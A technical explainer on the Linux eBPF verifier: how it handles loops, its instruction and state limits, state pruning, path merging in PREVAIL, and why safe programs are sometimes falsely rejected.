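Before the main simulation, the verifier finds the program's loops and the test that controls each one. Every path back to the start of a loop must go through its test. Otherwise, some iterations could skip the test, and it would not limit how many times the loop runs.

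The verifier then works through the loop body with symbols in place of values. If a branch splits the body in two and both sides add 1 to `i`, the verifier concludes that each pass adds 1. If the two sides disagree, it records the change as unknown. Compilers can also find more complicated formulas, but this version looks only for registers that change by the same amount s on every pass:

r_k = r_0 + k·s

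Here r_0 is the value at the start of the loop and r_k is the value after k passes. For the counter in the example, this gives i_k = i_0 + k. For a pointer that moves forward 8 bytes per pass, it gives p_k = p_0 + 8k.

When the main simulation reaches the loop, the verifier knows that i_0 is 0. The test compares `i` with N = 1000, so the loop can run at most

k_max = (N − i_0)/s = (1000 − 0)/1 = 1000

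times. The verifier now checks the body once with `i` anywhere from 0 to 999. After the increment the range is 1 to 1000, which lies within the range from 0 to 1000 that the formula predicts for the start of a pass. The second visit therefore adds nothing new, and the verifier is finished with the loop after two visits instead of a thousand. It also knows that `i` is exactly 1000 afterwards. The formula supplies what a repeated state lacks in an ordinary loop, which is a proof that the loop ends.

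For nested loops, the verifier analyzes the inner loop first. When it analyzes the outer loop, it treats every register the inner loop changes as unknown.

### When a second register has no formula

Suppose the body also contains `p = f(p)`, where `p` changes in a way that the analysis can't describe. The verifier widens `i` but still has to follow `p` from one value to the next. Because it no longer tracks the exact value of `i`, it can't rule out either continuing or leaving the loop on any pass. It therefore explores the code after the loop a thousand times, each time with a different value of `p`, although a real run can leave only after the last pass. If the loop is inside another, these false exits multiply and can quickly reach the instruction limit.

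Zingerman's prototype counts down the remaining iterations and uses the count to decide the outcome of the test. This leaves a single exit, but the verifier again has to follow the loop one iteration at a time. The countdown also affects several other parts of the verifier, which makes the code harder to reason about.

Zingerman proposed two simpler alternatives. The verifier could widen only when it has a formula for every register that the loop changes, and otherwise follow the loop as before. Or it could widen any changed register without a formula to every possible value, so that the simulation finds nothing new when it returns to the start of the loop. The second approach would handle every loop quickly, but if the program used `p` as an array index, the verifier could no longer prove that `p` was within bounds, and might reject programs that it accepts today.

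The prototype also handled only equality tests and unsigned comparisons of 64-bit numbers, while C loops often use signed or 32-bit counters. It found no formula for a variable `j` that the loop body sets equal to `i`. It assumed that nothing else would overwrite a register's value while it was saved on the stack, and the analysis could be unsound if that assumption was wrong.

Zingerman tested it on 6,705 programs from the kernel's own tests, Meta, Cilium and a collection of process schedulers. The verifier had to process more than 10,000 instructions for 382 of them. Of these, the count fell by more than half for 89 programs and by 10 to 50 percent for another 54, while it changed by less than 10 percent for 163. In the best cases, it fell from 230,000–340,000 instructions to 10,000–41,000.

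However, the verifier rejected 38 programs that it had previously accepted. Five of them reached the million-instruction limit, including three versions of one scheduler function. The other 33 failed early, 12 of them because of a single function that several schedulers share. A further 33 programs still passed but took more work to verify, 6 to 12 times as much for four versions of another scheduler function. The 38 newly rejected programs are only about 0.6 percent of the total, but they would no longer load for their users if a kernel update included such a change.

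On May 26, Zingerman posted a series of patches that find nested loops and use them to report which parts of a program used up the budget. Scalar evolution reached the main kernel later in the year. *Linux 7.4-rc2* (Torvalds, 2026), the November 8 announcement of a test version, lists a fix by Starovoitov that preserves the number of valid bytes behind a packet pointer in scalar evolution. The verifier needs that number to confirm that a program looping through a packet reads it safely. Between those dates, Starovoitov (2026) described scalar evolution in *Rust-BPF updates* as one of the known building blocks for supporting all of the Rust language, but said that a "more fundamental rewrite is still necessary".

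### Ending is not the same as ending soon

Bounded loops also limit how long a program can run. Each step of a real run corresponds to a step the verifier simulated, and if the verifier has followed every loop to its exit, no two steps of a run can correspond to the same simulated step. A program that passes under the million-instruction limit can therefore execute at most a million of its own instructions, apart from tail calls. This usually takes about a millisecond, plus the time spent in helpers.

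This limit disappears once the verifier stops following loops to the end. Nesting `bpf_loop` calls multiplies the number of iterations, while the verifier's work grows much more slowly. The times below assume one nanosecond per innermost iteration.

| Nested `bpf_loop` calls | Maximum iterations of the innermost body | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 million | 8 milliseconds |
| 2 | 7.0 × 10¹³ | 20 hours |
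| 3 | 5.9 × 10²⁰ | 19,000 years |

This is how Jia and colleagues produced their 800-second run and the estimate of millions of years. Their program repeatedly read and wrote random entries in a map while holding the RCU read lock, which prevents the kernel from freeing old copies of shared data that may still be in use. Readers are supposed to finish quickly, and the kernel detected a stall long before the 800 seconds were over. The program would have ended eventually, so in a strict sense the verifier correctly classified it as terminating. But the termination rule is meant to keep a program from locking up the kernel, and it failed to do that.

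Jia and colleagues wrote this program to cause trouble, but an honest mistake could have a similar effect. If two iterator loops of 100,000 iterations each are nested, the inner loop's body runs ten billion times. Even with an empty body, that would take about 12 seconds at the speed in Dwivedi's benchmark.

The timed version of `may_goto` is better, but its quarter-second limit isn't strict either. If each pass takes 10 microseconds, the first clock reading comes after about 0.66 seconds and only starts the timer. The loop then runs for another 0.66 seconds before the second reading stops it. Each function call also gets its own timer, so a function with such a loop gets a new allowance every time the program calls it. According to the commit message, a loop may run for longer than 250 milliseconds, and a limit on the whole program is left to future work on cancelling programs that are already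 running.

Even 250 milliseconds would be far too long in some places. On a server that handles a million packets per second, 250,000 packets would arrive while a packet filter was stuck in its loop. In a background task, the delay might go unnoticed.

### Safety before the run, termination during it

Termination is easier to enforce at run time than memory safety. A single bad write can corrupt the kernel immediately, so every access that the verifier can't prove safe needs a run-time check first. An extra loop iteration does no harm in itself, so an occasional check is enough. In Dwivedi's benchmark, an iteration of an empty loop took less than half a nanosecond, including the check.

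Jia and colleagues proposed a similar division in 2023. In their design, a safe programming language prevents invalid memory access and type errors, while the runtime enforces termination, for example with a timer that stops the program. But a timer may stop the program anywhere, even while it is holding a lock, and the kernel then has to clean up. `may_goto` avoids this problem because it leaves the loop only at a point the programmer chose, and the verifier has already checked the path from there to the end of the program, including the release of any locks. However, `may_goto` can't stop a program that is stuck somewhere else, such as in a slow helper function.

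Linux has also been moving in this direction. In 2024, LWN reported Starovoitov's view that arenas and `cond_break` move much of the verifier's static checking to run time. He expected this to let programmers build libraries for jobs such as regular expressions, which need loops and data structures that the verifier handles badly.

Zingerman plans to combine scalar evolution with Starovoitov's work on an analysis that removes unnecessary run-time checks. If scalar evolution failed to find a formula for a pointer in a loop, the kernel could keep the check and run the program a little more slowly instead of rejecting it.

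## Instruction and state limits: how checking every path uses up the budget

The verifier counts an instruction each time it simulates that instruction, so how much of the budget a program uses depends on how much checking it needs and only loosely on its length. A program of 38 instructions can use up a budget of one million, while one of several thousand may need only a small part of it.

### Where one million came from

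At first there were two separate limits. In Linux 3.18 a program could contain at most 4,096 instructions, and the verifier gave up after processing 32,768. The Cilium community's *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2021) lists how the second number grew:

| Linux version | Year | Instructions the verifier will process |
|---|---|---|
| 3.18 | 2014 | 32k |
| 4.7 | 2016 | 64k |
| 4.12 | 2017 | 96k |
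| 4.14 | 2017 | 128k |
| 5.2 | 2019 | 1 million |

Kernel developer Daniel Borkmann chose the 64k limit after experiments with larger real programs. Some limit was still necessary, because a specially crafted program could stay within 4,096 instructions yet make the verifier process more than 300,000.

Developers could raise the instruction limit to one million because the verifier had become faster. In the Linux kernel patch that made the change, Starovoitov reported that a typical x86 machine could process a million instructions in a tenth of a second. Before the improvements, a crafted program could take several seconds to verify despite the lower limit.

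The same patch dropped the 4,096-instruction limit for privileged users, who had found it confusing because a program of a few hundred instructions could still fail by hitting the other limit. Some applications would compile a program to handle 100 items, try to load it, and if that failed, lower the number and compile again. Unprivileged users still have the 4,096 limit. A privileged user's program can in theory be a million instructions long, but only if it has no branches.

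The verifier has several smaller limits too. Starovoitov raised the cap on branches waiting to be checked from 1,024 to 8,192 in another 2019 Linux kernel patch because valid programs were hitting it. Linux 4.16 introduced function calls, which can nest eight deep, counting the main program. The stack holds 512 bytes, a figure that also appears in Yu's 2026 slides.

| What the verifier limits | Maximum | If a program needs more |
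|---|---|---|
| Instructions processed | 1 million | rejected |
| Program length, unprivileged | 4,096 instructions | rejected |
| Branches waiting in the queue | 8,192 | rejected |
| Nested function calls | 8 levels | rejected |
| Stack | 512 bytes | rejected |
| States stored for one instruction | 64 | checking takes more steps |

The last limit guards against a malicious program that could make the verifier search through a very long list of states, which it stores so that it can recognize them later. According to the Linux kernel commit that introduced the limit, a program that reaches it may use up its instruction budget sooner but isn't rejected for reaching it, as it would be with the other limits. Cilium's programs needed slightly more steps after the change.

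### Twenty branches, a million paths

Suppose a program contains twenty if/else statements in a row. Each one doubles the number of paths, so there are

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

ways through the program. The verifier doesn't start from the beginning for each path, because it can resume from the branch it queued. Even so, if it follows every path, it processes the first test once, the second twice, the third four times, and so on up to the twentieth:

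1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575

The tests exceed the budget even without the code inside the branches. If each statement compiles to four instructions, the whole program has about 80.

Branches inside loops have the same effect. If there are two ways through the body of a loop, twenty iterations give the same million paths. *Simple and Precise Static Analysis of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (Gershuni, Amit and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from Cilium. An IPv6 packet can carry a chain of extension headers, and Cilium used a loop to skip over them. Because the loop contained several branches, the developers had to limit it to four headers. Only the size of a packet limits how many headers it can carry, so Cilium could not process some valid packets.

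Several loops in a row also multiply the number of paths, so the number of iterations a loop can have depends on the code around it. Another Cilium loop searched a cache by trying address prefixes from a list. The developers found the list's maximum length by experiment. When the surrounding code later became more complicated, they had to shorten the list, which made the program somewhat slower.

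Nested loops use a lot of the verifier's budget even without other branches. The program that viveksb007 compiled in two ways has an outer loop of 280 iterations and an inner loop of 300. That is only 84,000 inner passes, but each one adds about 13 to the verifier's count, for a total of almost 1.1 million. The verifier can't check the inner loop once and reuse the result, because the outer counter is different each time and so the state never matches an earlier one.

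### Recognizing a state

If the verifier really followed every path, few large programs would pass. State pruning is what makes the method workable, and Linux developers added it three days after the verifier's original code, in September 2014. Linux Plumbers Conference's *Making Sense of State Pruning*, a set of slides from 2025, explains it with a program of six instructions:

```
1: ...
2: if ... goto 4
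3: ...
4: ...
5: ...
6: exit
```

The verifier simulates instructions 1 to 6, then returns to the branch it queued at instruction 2. That branch skips instruction 3 and continues with 4, 5 and 6, which brings the total to nine simulated instructions. With pruning, the verifier saves its state when it first reaches instruction 4 and compares the new state with the saved one when it arrives there again. If the saved state covers the new one, the rest of the program is already known to be safe, and the verifier stops after simulating six instructions.

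The verifier can skip a path if the saved state covers the current one, even if the two aren't identical. If the saved state allowed R1 to be anything from 0 to 10, and R1 is now 0, the earlier check already included this case. But if the verifier has only checked R1 equal to 0, it still has to check a path where R1 is 7. The order in which it explores the branches can therefore affect how many instructions it processes, because it can skip the branch with the narrower range only if it has already checked the wider one.

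Saving and comparing states also takes time. Programs typically have a possible pruning point about every four instructions, and saving a state at each one would be wasteful. Since Linux 5.3, the verifier has normally saved a new state only if it has processed at least two jumps and eight instructions since the last one.

Pruning can reduce the number of instructions the verifier checks for the twenty if/else statements from over a million to a few hundred, provided the two sides of each statement lead to matching states. If each statement sets a different bit of a number that the program later uses as an array index, there are a million different states and pruning doesn't help.

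### Ignoring differences that don't matter

Two paths rarely arrive with every register and stack slot in a matching state, but many of the differences have no effect on safety. One of the slides' examples continues from a few earlier instructions:

```
4: r6 = r10
5: if r0 == 0 goto 7
6: r6 += -8
7: r7 = 42
8: r0 = *(u64 *)(r6 - 8)
9: exit
```

R6 points to one of two places on the stack when the verifier reaches instruction 7, depending on the path. Instruction 8 reads memory through R6, so the verifier has to check both cases. If the programmer adds another `r6 = r10` just before the read, the old value of R6 no longer matters at instruction 7, because the program will overwrite it before using it. A register like this is called dead, and the verifier can ignore it when it compares states.

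| Version | Length | Instructions processed |
|---|---|---|
| As shown | 10 | 13 |
| With a second `r6 = r10` | 11 | 12 |

The longer program is cheaper to check. (The kernel's count includes the instruction at which the verifier abandons a path, which is why the second version needs 12 and not 11.)

Linux's verifier has tracked which values are still live since version 4.14. Borkmann described how dead values could nearly double the verifier's work before then. When paths differed only in whether they had written to certain stack slots, the verifier treated their states as different even if the rest of the program never used those slots. Since Linux 6.15, the verifier has worked out which registers are live before it starts simulating the program, and 6.18 introduced a new analysis for stack slots.

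A value can also be live without affecting safety. Suppose a program adds up packet sizes and stores the total in a map. The total is live because the program will use it, but any number is safe to store there, so the verifier doesn't need to distinguish a total of 3 from a total of 7. Precision tracking, which Linux 5.3 added, lets it ignore such differences.

The verifier first assumes that a number's exact value doesn't matter. If the program then uses the number where the verifier must check it, such as in the size argument of a helper function, the verifier marks the number as precise and works backwards along the path to find where it came from. If R1 needs a mark and an earlier instruction added R2 to it, the verifier marks R2 too. If an instruction set R1 to a constant, the search for R1 ends there.

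### Why a small edit can tip a program over the limit

When a program is close to the limit, one extra loop iteration can make the verifier reject it. viveksb007's program passed with an outer loop of 255 iterations, after the verifier had processed 997,068 instructions, but failed with 256.

The effect of an edit on the verifier's work is often hard to predict. A new variable that stays live across a branch can keep two states from matching, and the verifier then has to check everything after that point twice. If this happens at several branches, the work multiplies. An edit can also change where the verifier saves its states, since that depends on how many instructions and jumps it has just processed.

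Starovoitov's 2019 patch mentions programs that passed the verifier only after developers added debugging messages, and others that failed after developers deleted code. Function calls probably explain this. Borkmann had found that many states match just after a call, and comparing them there cut the verifier's work by about 35 percent in some cases. A helper call also makes R1 to R5 unreadable, so states no longer differ in those registers. Printing a debugging message requires a helper call, so adding one can give the verifier another good opportunity to prune.

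A new compiler version can cause the same problems without any change to the source code. It may keep a value in a register instead of computing it again, move a value to the stack, swap the two sides of a branch, or copy a function into its caller. These changes don't affect what the program does, but they can change which states the verifier checks and in what order.

Programmers therefore can't calculate from their C code how much of the verifier's budget a program will use. According to the 2019 Linux kernel documentation, the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try to load it. The documentation also said that later kernels would accept every program that earlier ones had accepted, but *In search of a stable BPF verifier* (Alden, 2025) reports that new kernels do break existing programs.

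### Static and global functions

Functions can reduce repeated checking, but not in every case. In C, a function marked `static` is visible only within its own source file. When an eBPF program calls one, the verifier checks the function body using everything it has recorded about the arguments and the caller. It checks the body again at the next call, though pruning may let it stop early.

Starovoitov wrote a test in 2019 that shows how this adds up. The main program has about 1,200 instructions and calls a hash function of about 140 instructions 90 times, each time for a different position in a packet. If the verifier goes once through the whole function at each call, it processes

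1,200 + 90 × 140 = 13,800

instructions, although the program is only about 1,340 long. Branches inside the function could increase the total much further.

viveksb007's result seems to contradict this, because there a separate function made the program about 150 times cheaper to check. viveksb007 attributes the saving to pruning, since every call passes the same pointer. The compiler may also have helped. The function only reads memory and appears to return the same sum every time, so an optimizing compiler could call it once before the loop and reuse the result.

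Since Linux 5.6, the verifier has checked global functions, those without the `static` keyword, separately from their callers. It checks the body once, and at each call it only has to confirm that the arguments have the right types. This keeps the cost of a large function from growing with the number of calls. But the verifier then has to allow for any argument of the right type:

```c
int pick(unsigned int i)
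{
        return table[i];
}
```

Suppose `table` has ten entries and every caller passes a number from 0 to 9. `pick` can pass as a static function, because the verifier tracks the range of `i` at each call, but it fails as a global function, because the verifier must allow for any unsigned value of `i`. The programmer then has to add a bounds check inside the function, even though no caller will ever fail it. The range of a global function's return value is also lost, so the caller has to check the result before using it as an index, even if the function always returns a number below ten.

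Programmers can make each function static or global. A short function that depends on what its caller has already checked usually works better as static, while a long function that checks its own arguments is a good candidate for being global.

### Merging paths instead of following them

PREVAIL, a verifier Gershuni and colleagues presented in 2019, avoids path explosion by merging paths where they meet. If R1 is between 0 and 5 on one path and between 3 and 9 on another, PREVAIL continues with a single state in which R1 is between 0 and 9. It then checks the code after the merge once for both paths. Twenty if/else statements produce twenty merges instead of a million paths. PREVAIL also uses widening on loops, so it doesn't have to follow every iteration.

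Merging loses information, so the choice of what to record becomes more important. Suppose a program writes 8 bytes at a variable offset R5 in a packet. The write is safe if R5 + 8 is no more than the length of the packet. Both numbers are unknown, and separate ranges for them can't express this condition. PREVAIL therefore also records limits on the difference between two values, in the form

X − Y ≤ C

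where C is a constant. This method is known as the Zone domain.

Gershuni and colleagues tested PREVAIL on 192 programs from six projects, including the Linux kernel, Cilium and the intrusion-detection system Suricata. It proved all but one of them safe using Zone, but failed on 64 using ranges alone. A more expressive method called Polyhedra did worse than Zone on 21 programs because its software library stopped when certain numbers no longer fitted into 64 bits.

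This was a good result for a method that discards so much path information, but it doesn't show that PREVAIL falsely rejects fewer programs than Linux. The Linux verifier had already accepted the programs in the collection, because developers publish programs that load. The researchers had also left out a few programs with features that PREVAIL did not support. To find programs that Linux had rejected, they searched project histories for changes that developers had made to satisfy the verifier. They found nine false rejections due to imprecision and six cases in which a program had hit the complexity limit. PREVAIL accepted the original code in all 15 cases. This shows that merging can succeed where the Linux verifier fails, but not how often it would.

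PREVAIL's advantage was clearest in a test with two string comparisons in a row. Each comparison can end at any byte, so the number of paths grows with the square of the string length. The Linux verifier hit its limit at 69 iterations, while PREVAIL's time grew only in proportion to the length. The test used Linux 4.19, which predates the million-instruction budget, so a newer kernel would probably get further before hitting its limit.

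The Linux verifier was faster on every ordinary program. PREVAIL took up to 5.2 seconds per program, and the largest programs needed around 1.5 GB of memory, which Gershuni and colleagues considered unacceptable inside a kernel. PREVAIL also did not yet check that loops end. Later versions use less memory and enforce termination by limiting how many instructions a program can execute. Microsoft uses PREVAIL in eBPF for Windows, which it released as open source in 2021.

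### What merging loses

A program can be safe on every path and still look unsafe when a verifier merges the paths. Suppose it has a 16-byte buffer and an if/else statement that sets an offset and a length. After the branches meet, it calls a helper function that writes that many bytes at that offset.

| State | Offset | Length | Latest possible end of the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| First branch | 0 | 16 | 16 |
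| Second branch | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| After merging | 0 to 8 | 8 to 16 | 24 |

A verifier that follows each path separately finds that the write always ends at byte 16. After merging, the ranges also allow an offset of 8 with a length of 16, which never occurs in a real run. Zone doesn't rule out this combination, because it limits the difference between the offset and the length, while safety depends on their sum. Octagon, a method that needs more computation, can also record sums. In the 2019 tests it accepted no more programs than Zone did, which suggests that such cases were rare in that collection.

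The same problem can affect a register that only one branch sets. In a May 2026 message on the Linux kernel mailing list, Seunghyeon Lee gave an example in which R2 holds a number from 0 to 5 on one path and has no value on the other. The merged state has to treat R2 as unset, so the verifier rejects any later use of it. The rejection is correct if the program might read R2 while it is unset, but not if the program sets R2 only when R1 is nonzero and checks that R1 is nonzero again before reading R2. Following the paths separately shows that this read is safe, while a simple merge loses the connection between the two registers.

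Lee had proposed merging states in Linux for programs without loops. Starovoitov replied that a special case for such programs was not interesting, because almost all programs now contain loops. He said the general approach was viable, however, and that a prototype of a merging verifier was already under way. By late November, the Linux kernel development tree included several changes by Starovoitov to code for the "join of states".

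## How safe programs come to be rejected

Many false rejections happen because the verifier stops at an instruction it can't prove safe, not because the program exceeds the instruction limit. The verifier may have lost a fact that was clear a few instructions earlier, or the compiler may have left that fact out of the bytecode. Sometimes the cause is a bug in the verifier.

### A branch that can never run

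Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, gives a short example of lost precision. A helper function returns a random 32-bit number in R0, and the program continues:

```
1: w1 = w0
2: w1 s>>= 31
3: w1 &= -134
4: if w1 s> -1 goto 7
5: if w1 != -136 goto 7
6: r1 = r2
7: r0 = 0
8: exit
```

w1 means the lower 32 bits of R1, and the letter s marks a signed operation. Instruction 2 shifts w1 right by 31 places and fills the gap with copies of its sign bit. The result is −1 (32 ones) if the number was negative and 0 otherwise. Instruction 3 keeps only the bits that are also 1 in −134, so w1 is now either −134 or 0. Instruction 4 jumps away if it is 0. Instruction 5 jumps if w1 is not −136, and since only −134 reaches it, it always jumps. Instruction 6 uses R2, which is unreadable after the helper call, but it never runs.

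| Point in the program | Real values of w1 | What the verifier records |
|---|---|---|
| After instruction 2 | −1 or 0 | −1 to 0, all 32 bits unknown |
| After instruction 3 | −134 or 0 | −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,514, three bits known to be 0 |
| After 4, no jump | −134 | −2,147,483,648 to −134, top bit also known to be 1 |
| After 5, no jump | none | exactly −136 |

The range after the shift is exact, but the record of individual bits is not, because it can mark a bit as unknown but can't show that all 32 bits are the same. The verifier uses this record to compute the result of the AND and then derives the new range from that result, so it treats 29 bits as if they could vary independently. After instruction 4, it still allows 2²⁸ values (about 268 million), although a real run has only one. One of the allowed values is −136, so the verifier continues to instruction 6, finds that R2 is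 unreadable, and rejects the program.

If the verifier had recorded an ordinary range of −134 to 0 after the AND, it could have excluded −136. Sun's patches keep the AND rule unchanged and have user space prove that the branch is impossible.

### Rules that give away too much

Better rules for individual operations can prevent some of these rejections, but they are hard to write. *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, by Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, illustrates the difficulty with a number from 142 to 145 and another from 13 to 15. Applying AND only to the ends of the two ranges gives results between 1 and 14. But the full set of results is 0, 1, 12, 13, 14 and 15, so a rule that used only the ends would be unsound. Trying every pair is impractical for large ranges.

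Multiplication is simpler, yet the verifier's old rule for it was very cautious. If either number might be negative or larger than 32 bits, the verifier recorded that the product could be anything. In this program, R1 starts out unknown:

| Instruction | Exact range of R1 | Range under the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| `r1 = r1 & 15` | 0 to 15 | 0 to 15 |
| `r1 = r1 - 10` | −10 to 5 | −10 to 5 |
| `r1 = r1 * -5` | −25 to 50 | any 64-bit number |

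The new rule multiplies each end of one signed range by each end of the other and keeps the smallest and largest products. Here, −10 × −5 is 50 and 5 × −5 is −25. Shachnai and colleagues print −75 as the lower limit, which would be right if the original range went up to 15. If any product overflows, the verifier still falls back to the full range.

Shachnai and colleagues compare two versions of a rule by using a tool called Agni to turn the kernel's C code into logical formulas. A solver then checks that the new version's result always lies within the old one's. Even if it does, the improvement may not matter, because it may only affect ranges that the verifier never reaches. Each register starts as either a known constant or completely unknown, and only the program's instructions can produce anything in between. So they also searched for real programs of up to four instructions on which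 the two versions differ. They found one for each of the five kernel patches they tested, including their own multiplication rule, which has been part of Linux since version 6.14. These programs show that the old rules were less precise in practice, but not that anyone had written a program that needed the new ones.

### Forgotten connections

The verifier rejects some programs even though its range for every register is exact. In the program that stored two call stacks in one buffer, the position and size of the second write always add up to the length of the buffer, but the verifier can't record a relationship between two registers. With a 64-byte buffer, only 65 combinations of position and size can occur, and all of them fit. The two separate ranges allow 65² = 4,225 combinations, of which 2,080 would overrun the buffer.

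The verifier can even lose the connection between a variable and its own copy. Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues (2025), in *eBPF Misbehavior Detection*, give an example along these lines:

```c
uint32_t array[11];
uint32_t x = ctx_value;
if (x < 11) {
        res = compute_value();
        array[x] = res;
}
```

The compiler keeps `x` on the stack and loads it into a register for the comparison. The verifier then records that the register holds a number from 0 to 10. The copy on the stack is in the same range, but the verifier updates its record of that copy only if the copy starts at a multiple of 8 bytes. This one doesn't. The program then reuses the register while computing `res`, so it has to load `x` from the stack again. The verifier now treats `x` as unknown and rejects the write to the array.

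A developer working on process schedulers spent hours on this problem. It isn't visible in the C code because the compiler decides where to put `x` on the stack.

### What compilers do to correct C

A compiler has to preserve what a program does, but it doesn't have to keep the program easy to verify. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* describes a case from Cilium that involves `ctx->data`, the address where a packet starts. The kernel's interface declares this field as a 32-bit integer, although it stands for a pointer. R7 holds the context pointer here:

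| Instruction | What the verifier records |
|---|---|
| `r9 = *(u32 *)(r7 + 76)` | R9 is a packet pointer |
| `w6 = w9` | R6 is a number from 0 to 4,294,967,295 |
| `r2 = *(u8 *)(r6 + 22)` | rejected, because R6 is not a pointer |

The verifier recognizes the field and marks R9 as a pointer. But the compiler copies the value with a 32-bit instruction because the field is declared as 32 bits. The verifier treats the 32-bit copy as an ordinary number, so the program can't use it as an address.

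The Rex researchers count this as a false rejection. The C code is correct, but the compiled program would be unsafe on a 64-bit machine. When the kernel loads a program, it replaces the read of `data` with a read of the full 64-bit address. The 32-bit copy would then cut off the upper half, and the next instruction would read from the wrong place. The underlying problem is the misleading declaration of `data`. Cilium's developers got around it by reading the field with inline assembly, which the compiler does not optimize.

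Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduce another case, in which a program looks for the UDP header after either an IPv4 or an IPv6 header. The program sets `udph` to the first byte after the IPv4 header if its pointer to that header isn't null, and to the first byte after the IPv6 header otherwise. It returns early if the 8-byte UDP header would run past `data_end`. Otherwise it reads the destination port from `udph`.

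At one point the verifier has `udph` in R5 as a packet pointer with an offset of 34, where a UDP header starts after an Ethernet header and a basic IPv4 header. On another path, R5 is just the number 40, and the verifier rejects the read. An IPv6 header is 40 bytes long, so the verifier was apparently following a path on which the pointer to that header was null. The bounds check doesn't help on that path, because 48 (40 plus the 8-byte UDP header) is never greater than a real packet address.

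Zheng and colleagues attribute the rejection to the compiler, which merged the two branches and hid the pointer's type from the verifier. The developer's fix changed how the compiler handled the code but not the program's logic.

Turning off compiler optimization doesn't solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues also show a tiny program that the verifier rejects when it is compiled without optimization. The program passes a context field to a function that adds 1. According to the Rex researchers, many existing programs pass only at optimization level 2.

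The compiler could also run a verifier to catch optimizations that make a program unverifiable. Alden (2024), in *LLVM improvements for BPF verification*, reports that Alan Jowett suggested using PREVAIL. But PREVAIL rejects some programs in which taking one branch always means taking a later one, and the compiler can create that pattern when it tries to avoid repeating a test. Another participant had programs that needed to run on many kernels with different verifiers, so checking against a single verifier would not be enough.

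### Contradictions that go unnoticed

Sometimes the verifier has recorded enough information to rule out a branch but fails to combine it. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe a register with a recorded range of 0 to 15 whose known bits are 1111, so its value must be 15. The program tests whether the value is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it followed both branches. On the "at most 10" branch, it narrowed the range to 0 to 10, then used the known bits to raise the lower limit to 15, which gave an impossible range from 15 to 10.

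No number lies in such a range, so no real run can take this branch. But the verifier could not represent an empty set of values, so it logged an internal error, reset the register's range to every possible value, and kept checking the branch. Kernel developers have been fixing such contradictions individually for more than three years.

Other contradictions are harder to spot. If the known bits are x100, the register can only be 4 or 12. A range of 5 to 11 contradicts this because it falls between the two values and contains neither. Vishwanathan and colleagues detect such cases with a function called `tnum_step`, which finds the next number after a given one that the known bits allow. Given 5, it returns 12, which is above the upper limit of 11, so the verifier can abandon the branch. The function takes a fixed number of steps however many values are possible, and it is now part of Linux.

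The five safe programs that only their modified verifier accepts all have a branch that is impossible for this reason. The other branch prepares a value correctly, while the impossible one breaks a rule or leaves behind a value that later code can't use safely:

| What goes wrong on the impossible branch | Rule at stake |
|---|---|
| The program writes 600 bytes below the top of a 512-byte stack | stack bounds |
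| It uses a null pointer as an address | valid pointers |
| It reads R8 without having set it | initialized registers |
| It reads 1,000 bytes into the context, past the end | context bounds |
| It passes a number to a helper that needs a context pointer | argument types |

These programs show that a missed contradiction can cause almost any kind of rejection. But Vishwanathan and colleagues made them for this purpose, so they don't show how often it happens.

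The unchanged verdicts on 5,563 existing configurations don't settle that either. They include 1,820 kernel tests that should pass, 1,514 that should fail, and 2,229 configurations of Cilium programs, all of which pass. The standard verifier already gave the expected answer every time, so the new check had no unexpected rejections to correct. The result does show that the new check didn't introduce any wrong verdicts on these configurations.

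The check would not help with Sun's shift-and-mask program. After instruction 5, the verifier has recorded the value −136, which fits both the range and the known bits. The check would find no contradiction because the AND has already discarded the information that would have revealed one.

### Mistakes in the verifier's code

Researchers often look for verifier bugs by fuzzing, which means generating many random programs and checking for failures. Most earlier fuzzers ran the accepted programs and looked for memory errors or values outside the verifier's ranges. This method can't reveal false rejections, because a rejected program never runs.

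Lyu and colleagues wrote down what each eBPF instruction does and what makes it safe. Their checker turns a program and these rules into logical formulas, which a solver uses to determine whether the program is safe, without approximating the program's values. If the solver and the verifier give different results, one of them is wrong. The specification covers 171 instruction codes and the 50 most frequently used of 455 helper and other kernel functions.

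In three months of intermittent testing, they found 15 bugs. Three let unsafe programs through and nine caused false rejections. Of the other three, one allowed pointless atomic operations on private memory and two were runtime errors in the verifier. They attribute four of the false-rejection bugs to imprecise tracking, four to incorrect code and one to inconsistent rules.

One of the coding mistakes affected this ordinary piece of C:

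```c
uint32_t array[4];
array[0] = 1;
array[1] = 2;
```

The verifier rejected the second assignment as an "attempt to corrupt spilled pointer on stack". It manages the stack in 8-byte slots, the size of a pointer, and each slot holds two elements of this array. A program without permission to leak kernel addresses must not overwrite half of a pointer, because it could then read the other half as a number. But the verifier never checked whether the slot contained a pointer, and here it contained the number 1. Kernel developers have since fixed this bug.

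Another bug involved an atomic exchange, which swaps the contents of a register with a value in memory. If the same register holds both the address and the value to store, the verifier first checks the read and records that the register now contains a number. When it then checks the write, it rejects the program because the register no longer appears to hold a valid address. A processor performs the exchange as a single operation, using the original address throughout.

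The verifier treated AND operations on pointers inconsistently. It accepted an atomic AND on a pointer in memory but rejected an ordinary AND on the same pointer. Both turn a pointer into a number and carry the same risk of leaking an address, so Lyu and colleagues argue that privileged users should be allowed to do either.

Kernel developers had fixed eight of the 15 bugs by the time of publication. Three that cause false rejections come from basic design limits, and Lyu and colleagues write that maintainers usually give such problems lower priority than security holes.

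### Why more precision has a cost

The solver that Lyu and colleagues used is far more precise than the verifier, but it took about 10 seconds on average for programs of 5 to 30 instructions. Less ambitious improvements can be very fast; the check for contradictions added only 1.48 percent to verification time on average.

Precision also affects state pruning, though, because a more precise state covers fewer later ones. If a new rule narrows the saved range of R1 from 0 to 10 down to 0 to 5, the verifier can no longer skip a path where R1 is 7. This happened with one of Cilium's programs, where the contradiction check made the verifier process 11 to 29 more instructions, out of a total of about 205,000. On a few other configurations, the verifier processed 14 fewer instructions because the check cut off impossible paths.

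Every new kind of fact the verifier tracks also needs more code. Sun points out that if developers add a field to the verifier's state, they have to decide how each instruction changes it and how to compare it during pruning. They may also have to fit it into the code that tracks which values are live and which numbers' exact values matter.

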